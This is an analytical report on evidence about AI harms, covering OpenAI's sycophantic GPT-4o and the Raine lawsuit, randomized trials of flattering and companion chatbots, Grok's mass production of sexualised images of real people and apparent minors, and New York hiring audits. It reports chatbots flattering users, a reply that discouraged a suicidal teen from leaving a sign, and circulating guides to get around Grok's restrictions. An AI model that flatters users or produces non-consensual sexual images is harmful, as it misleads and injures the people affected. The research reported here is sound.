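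The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from October 2025, after OpenAI had moved most users to a newer model, GPT-5. Four employees told the Times that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had declared a "Code Orange" and written of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder connects the target to OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion, which the company can justify only with extraordinary revenue growth.

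The memo shows that OpenAI's managers saw a commercial drawback in a safer chatbot and set a growth target with that in mind. It was written six months after the release decision, so it can't explain that decision, and wanting more users is not itself a departure from any principle.

Some of the pressure came from users, who protested when OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o. The company kept it available, then set a new retirement date of 13 February 2026. Users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o every day, and converts this to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be several times higher. Either way, they were a small share of OpenAI's customers, so the company could act responsibly by retiring the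 model without risking much of its business.

### Counting users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated what share of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress when they talk to it. Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, notes that Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning was 0.15%, which would be 1.2 million people.

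| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would count some people twice.

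These figures measure distress among users, not how much of it ChatGPT caused. People had suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed, and some people now share such thoughts with ChatGPT. The figure of 1.2 million would be the same whether ChatGPT persuaded most of these people to call a friend or made most of them worse. To measure harm, researchers need to know how similar people fare without the chatbot, which randomised trials of chatbot use try to find out. The third row comes closest to measuring an effect of the product, since people can't become attached to ChatGPT without using it, but attachment doesn't always leave them worse off.

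The estimates may also miscount people in distress. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If 1,000 people in a million are planning suicide, a detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 800 people correctly and 999 by mistake. But the figure for suicidal planning covers only explicit indicators, so it leaves out people who hint at their plans or keep them to themselves.

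How the model answers such people is easier to attribute to OpenAI. The company asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare its models' answers in difficult conversations. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer in conversations about other serious mental health problems. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

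In a separate automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were handling badly, which lowers the older model's score and makes the improvement look larger than most users would notice.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, a high school student in California, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his wish to die. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, two weeks before the sycophantic update. The case therefore concerns the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI withdrew.

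In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, argue that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm to keep users talking. In *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, Ostrovsky (2025) explains that the amendment changed the accusation from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

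| Version | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse, for example with "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and don't change or quit the conversation; never encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Take extra care in risky situations; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content, but the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains |

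The May 2024 change removed a clear limit, but its wording doesn't establish the motive. A flat refusal also treats a suicidal person badly, and a company could have dropped it for that reason alone. Internal messages that compared the rules by how long users stayed in conversation would be much stronger evidence of motive. The lawyers also point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, after the second change. The increase fits their theory, though a teenager whose condition was worsening might have written more under the old rules too.

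The family also claims that Altman brought the launch of GPT-4o forward to beat Google, an allegation the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported from the original complaint. The amended complaint gives the dates as 13 May for OpenAI and 14 May for Google, and alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. It cites press reports for the claim that OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into a week. The Washington Post reported the one-week evaluation but not that months had been planned, and the tests it described were for catastrophic risks.

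The lawyers have better evidence from OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single prompts. It scored 73.5% in later tests with several rounds of conversation, which are closer to how Adam used it. Harder questions may account for part of the difference, but on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

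In its court response in November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to the Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Both sides may be describing the chats accurately. In one exchange quoted by the family, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions for someone to find, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. That answer is unacceptable even alongside a hundred referrals to a helpline, but it doesn't prove that he would otherwise have lived. Each side has quoted selectively from thousands of chats, much as both sides did in the dispute over Meta's internal messages, but here a jury could read the whole record.

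### Where the lawsuits stand

More lawsuits followed. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle them all. Of the seven sets of plaintiffs who asked for coordination, four had lost a relative and three were suing over harm to themselves. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a judge took charge.

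The lawsuits have progressed slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. By then Microsoft was also a defendant. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the families, announced further suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

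Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general cite sycophancy as a way of making users dependent, and OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as part of a façade. New Mexico won its jury verdict against Meta with a similar argument about misleading statements. Such a case may be easier to prove than the Raines', because a state can show that a statement was misleading without showing what caused a particular death. However, the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one set of allegations made in eight courts rather than eight separate investigations.

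None of these filings is a finding against OpenAI. But plaintiffs can use the courts to demand what OpenAI left out of its reviews, such as the results of its April trial and what the expert testers wrote.

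## Controlled experiments on codes of ethics and on chatbot users

Experiments can help estimate what developers would have done without a code of ethics, or how users would have fared without ChatGPT. Interviews with developers and OpenAI's count of users in distress can't show this. When researchers assign people to groups at random, the groups should be similar on average in every other way, so a later difference between them probably comes from what the researchers gave them. Differences between groups are harder to interpret when people choose for themselves how much to use a chatbot. If people who talk to it for an hour a day are lonelier than people who talk to it for five minutes, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may use it more because they were already lonely.

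### Does a code change developers' decisions?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the new version on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

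Everyone then considered the same 11 scenarios, many of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose to write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in this scenario or any other, for students or professionals. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

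This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. If a code raised the share of professionals who choose the better action from 50% to 65%, a study with about 50 people in each group would be more likely to miss the effect than to detect it. The participants also faced no deadline, manager or bonus, and reading a code for a few minutes is a poor substitute for having an employer teach and enforce it. Because the control group had read about strong ethical standards, the experiment tested only whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement of good intentions. It also concerned software in general, not AI. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in other fields in which having a code reduced unethical decisions, and others that found no effect.

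None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the test-evading software, while some of the other students would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that stories about the consequences of real decisions could influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But the researchers didn't randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

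### Flattering advice about a quarrel

The main causal question about chatbots is whether a design that pleases users also harms them. Sycophancy is the obvious case to test because training on user ratings can encourage it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models approved 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average gap in percentage points across three sets of questions, which is larger than a 49% increase would be. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had condemned the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of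 them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table gives the effect of the flattering version compared with the disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

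| | Imagined quarrels (two experiments) | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. All of these effects come from comparing randomly assigned groups. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system rather than a person lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence.

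The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear which version changed people's minds. If people were less willing to make amends after flattery than after criticism, flattery may have lowered their willingness or criticism may have raised it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often interpreted replies meant to be neutral as approval.

A later experiment did include a neutral version, in which a second AI step removed approving language from the replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't overturn the earlier result,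 which was about willingness to apologise, but it does suggest that part of the earlier gap came from the disapproving chatbot. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both the earlier experiments and this one, so it is harder to dismiss as a rival team's objection.

### When flattering advice still helps

Comparing two chatbots also doesn't show whether people would be better off without one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) addressed this with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision that economists often study, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

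The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). Advice that simply reinforced their views should have moved them further apart, and 82% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. Participants with the chatbot also gave more accurate answers to questions that had a correct one. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

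Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn to discount flattery while still picking up useful facts and counterarguments. Regular AI users moved closer together than occasional users did, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't assign people to either group.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because flattery can make advice worse and still leave it better than none. The decisions studied also differ, since few people feel as defensive about an investment as about a family quarrel. Convergence isn't always an improvement, because two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger may simply have different values.

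The studies conflict more directly over whether users want flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful.

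The studies may have reached different results because they gave participants different alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants could choose a chatbot with the approval removed, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one. People may like a moderate amount of flattery and dislike more. In that case, commercial pressure would discourage companies from removing sycophancy but wouldn't push them to keep increasing it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

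### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People who confide in a chatbot usually do so repeatedly, so a single conversation may reveal little about the effect on them. The first large trial to last several weeks was a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

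| Comparison | Result | Did the researchers assign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use | Yes, but they adjusted the result for time spent |
| Personal topics instead of a free choice | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence and problematic use | Yes, with the same adjustment |
| More minutes a day | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, less time with people | No, participants chose |
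| End of the trial compared with the start | Slightly less loneliness, less time with people | No, everyone had a chatbot |

The third row attracted the most concern, but it shows only a correlation. The researchers controlled for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and used the chatbot more as a result. The last row doesn't establish an effect either, because the study had no group without a chatbot. As Fang and colleagues point out, holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

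Even the first two rows are less secure than a simple comparison of random groups, because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot. People with the expressive voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4. Someone who types to a plain chatbot for ten minutes may want company more than someone who listens to a lively voice for ten minutes, so comparing people who spent equally long could make voice look better than it is. The trial also gives little information about people who confide in a chatbot for hours, since even its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

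People in studies without random assignment also choose their own chatbot use, which makes its effects hard to isolate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links more intense use of social chatbots to lower well-being later, after adjusting for earlier well-being. Less time with people accounted for only a small part of the link, with an estimate of −0.02 compared with −0.11 for the rest. A worsening illness, for example, could lower someone's well-being and also lead them to seek a chatbot's company.

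### Chatbots that try to be a friend

A chatbot can also please users by behaving like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and sought a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions every weekday for four weeks.

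The friendlier versions made people more attached. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. People also found the friendlier versions more engaging, but this difference shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth as the novelty wore off. A company that chooses a design using ratings of single answers, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up button, would therefore overestimate how much people will like it after a month.

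The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the plausible range was only 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial would probably have detected any average effect that wasn't very small. Serious harm to a few people can still go unnoticed in an average, and a general sample of adults includes few people in crisis.

Kirk and colleagues also assigned the topic of conversation. After a month, people who discussed their emotional lives had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics. The researchers also compared both groups with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once. The politics group was doing better than the one-conversation group, and the emotional group was doing about the same. The emotional conversations therefore seem more likely to have failed to help than to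 have done harm, but people weren't randomly assigned to the one-conversation group.

Another trial also found little effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot daily for three weeks with people who played word games for the same period. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The chatbot users reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three, which does not support the fear that chatbots quickly replace people's interest in company.

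In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those who used a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend less time with other people. The researchers argue that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends and relatives seem less understanding by comparison. They chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations.

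### Taking the chatbot away

Studying what happens when people start using a chatbot will become harder as fewer people remain who have never used one. Researchers can instead pay existing users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

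Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. They also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working didn't measurably change.

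Flattery and companionship probably don't explain much of this, because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. If losing such conversations explains the result, chatbot users would still lose some human contact even if a company removed all sycophancy from its chatbot.

The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and people who expect a break from technology to make them more sociable may report that it did. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the one-day group lost mainly its less lonely members, the two-week group would look better than it should. A statistical correction for dropouts gave similar results, but such corrections can only account for differences the researchers measured.

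Zhao and colleagues also found that giving up AI did not reduce loneliness more among people who had used it for longer each day. If long daily use caused much of the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. The result therefore gives reason to suspect that lonely people use chatbots more, though it relies on participants' own estimates of how long they used AI. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, but they had chosen when to join.

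### Varying commercial pressure

These experiments can show how a code affects developers' stated choices, or how a chatbot affects its users. None of them varies commercial pressure, so they can't show whether deadlines or competition lead a company to neglect a code or release a harmful design. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people want to return to a chatbot, which gives companies a motive to allow it but doesn't prove that any company acted on that motive.

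A large company could run the missing experiment on whether deadlines cause teams to neglect safety. For example, it could take 40 teams preparing to release AI features and give 20 of them, chosen at random, four extra weeks before launch. Outside assessors who didn't know which teams had the extra time could then count the safety tests each team ran and the faults it left unfixed. If the teams with more time tested more thoroughly, that would support practitioners who blame deadlines. If those teams spent the extra weeks adding features, the cause would more likely be what the company rewards.

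Testing the effect of rivals is harder, because a company can't assign competitors to its teams. Researchers could give AI developers a written description of the same release decision and vary only whether a competitor is about to launch, though the answers would again be hypothetical. They could also repeat the laboratory race between two AI companies, but give some players no opponent. Players would have real money at stake, and any difference between the two groups in how often they took the unsafe option would be an effect of competition.

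## Tests of deployed systems: Grok's images and New York's hiring tools

Outsiders can also examine AI systems that are already in use. They can collect a system's public outputs and count how often a particular kind appears. They can send the system their own requests, which shows what it will do but not how often people ask for it. If a law or the operator gives them access, they can audit its records.

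Outsiders used the first two methods on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, when it produced sexualised images of real people around New Year 2026. General laws on illegal content applied, but the EU did not yet have a specific ban on AI systems that make such images. New York City's law on hiring tools relies on audits, and researchers have tried to check whether employers obey it.

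### xAI's rules on images

xAI owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. Users can ask the account to alter a photo, and Grok posts the result where anyone can see it.

The January 2025 version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited users from depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" and from sexualising or exploiting children. These rules forbid users to request such images, but they don't commit xAI to making Grok refuse the requests. They also leave unclear which images of adults are banned, since a picture of a real woman in a bikini may not count as pornographic even if she never agreed to it.

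In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photos. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, dates the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from that date, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

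On 2 January, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Grok had published images of minors in apparent violation of xAI's policy. This looks like non-implementation, because xAI had a written rule against sexualising children but had not made Grok follow it reliably.

### How researchers estimated three million images

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. The CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in the eleven days from 29 December. It counted an image as sexualised if it realistically showed a person in a sexual position or situation; in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing; or with sexual fluids.

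According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH used an AI tool to identify the sexualized images. A CCDH spokesperson told the South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked the tool's results.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and that 101 of those appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the 4.6 million images, so the estimated total is about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

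Chance alone could have made the sample slightly unrepresentative. With 20,000 images, the usual 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, which gives a range of 2.97 to 3.03 million. The estimate for children is less precise, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because it depends on only 101 images.

Sorting mistakes could matter more than chance, particularly in the count of images showing children. If the tool wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of the other images as showing a sexualised child, and nobody corrected the mistakes, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, so the CCDH describes the people in these images as "likely" children.

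The larger figure, 3 million, is an estimate of all sexualised images, including any made with consent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would have met the definition, although he had obviously consented to it. The CCDH didn't look at the users' requests, so it couldn't tell altered photos of real people from pictures of invented ones, or know who had consented. The number made without consent is therefore smaller than 3 million by an unknown amount.

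Conger and colleagues made a separate, more cautious estimate. They used one AI model to find images of women among 525,000 images that Grok had posted and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2025), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covered an earlier period that included several days before the surge.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
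|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53%, with no estimate of the total |

The percentages differ because the researchers counted different things, but in all three counts, revealing or sexualised images made up a large share of what Grok posted. The agreement is useful because the CCDH is a campaigning organisation with a history of conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

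Such counts depend on access that a company can restrict. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into non-consensual sexual images on the network. Researchers could count Grok's images largely because Grok posted them publicly. Nobody outside xAI could have counted images that people made privately in the Grok app.

### The people in the images

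Users needed only an ordinary photo posted online, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out. The people in the images included celebrities, politicians and women with no public role. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on X on 5 January, demanding that the image be deleted.

Engadget reports that some images stayed online at their direct web addresses after the posts were deleted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

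The cause of this harm is easier to establish than a chatbot's effect on someone's loneliness. Grok made and published the image, and the person in it lost control of their likeness, however they felt afterwards. Some users might have turned to another tool if Grok had refused, but they would have had to find one and publish the result themselves. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and single images aren't equivalent, but the comparison suggests that Grok added a great deal to the fake sexual material that already existed.

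The counts don't show how many people were affected, because one person could appear in hundreds of images. They also can't show how many of those people left X, lost work or became afraid to post photos.

### What xAI changed

X first limited Grok's image creation to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues and on 9 January according to Engadget. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still create them. Engadget objected that this had turned the problem into "a premium feature".

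On 14 January X went further and said it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use Grok's X account to depict real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that Grok would also stop generating such images wherever the images were illegal. X declared "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By then Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok.

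The January limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Apple and Google continued to offer the app despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other organisations asking them to act. Their store rules explicitly prohibit apps of this kind, and they had removed similar ones from other developers. This suggests that they applied their rules less strictly to a large partner, though neither explained its decision to Engadget.

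In June WIRED magazine checked images that users had made public on Grok's website and still found sexual deepfakes of well-known women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the ones WIRED had found. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

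This shows that the company had left a similar problem unsolved on another of its services. It doesn't clearly establish that the company broke its January promise about altering photos, because that promise concerned Grok's account on X.

The company has also rewritten its policy, and the later version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, specifically forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". The new wording is stronger, but it is still a rule for users. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. At the same time, xAI was defending itself against lawsuits that sought to hold it responsible for what Grok makes (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

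### Regulators and the EU ban

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties under investigation, including assessing the risk of illegal content and protecting users from it. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but continued the investigation.

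In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had met its duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports Ofcom's finding that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X, a fault X has since corrected. It also credits Reuters with finding that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when the user said the person shown had not consented. Tests like the one by Reuters show that a safeguard can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails.

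Ofcom may not be able to deal with every version of Grok. Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover all chatbots, which limits what the regulator can do about standalone ones, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a risk. In one of them, X acknowledged that people who share child sexual abuse material try hard to evade its controls, but rated the spread of such material as a "low risk item".

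Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or related closely enough to it to belong in the reports. If the Commission agrees, the reports would be a good example of paper compliance, because X completed a required assessment but left out the feature that caused the trouble. The Commission had not decided by early December.

Meanwhile, the EU has adopted a more specific rule. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell a system designed to make such material, or any system without reasonable measures to prevent its creation, and that deployers may not use a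 system to make it.

The requirement for reasonable measures matters most for Grok, which is a general chatbot rather than a dedicated "nudifying" app. It gives xAI a duty that the company's policy had placed on users. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. Regulators and courts will still have to decide how often a safeguard can fail before it is no longer "reasonable".

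Enforcement may also be uneven. Each member state must name an authority to enforce the ban, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for doing so. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule before enforcing its existing ones.

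### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, requires the yearly bias audit to cover differences between the sexes, between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of the two.

The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

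| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 150 | 45 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

The women's ratio is below the 0.8 rule of thumb. Three more women would have raised it to exactly 0.8, so a small change in the data can change whether a tool meets that threshold.

A hiring tool can have equal selection rates by sex and by race but still select some combinations of the two less often. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 50 white men, 30 Black men, 30 white women and 50 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, so every ratio for sex or race alone is 1. But Black men and white women each have a ratio of 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6.

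The law sets no pass mark, so it relies on publicity. Publicity is meant to let applicants avoid employers with unfair tools, which should lead employers to demand fairer ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same tool and publish different ratios.

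### 391 employers and 18 audits

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as if they were applying for jobs (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors.

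They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, and 14 of those had posted an audit. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents. The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, restaurants or warehouses.

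The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's definition, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

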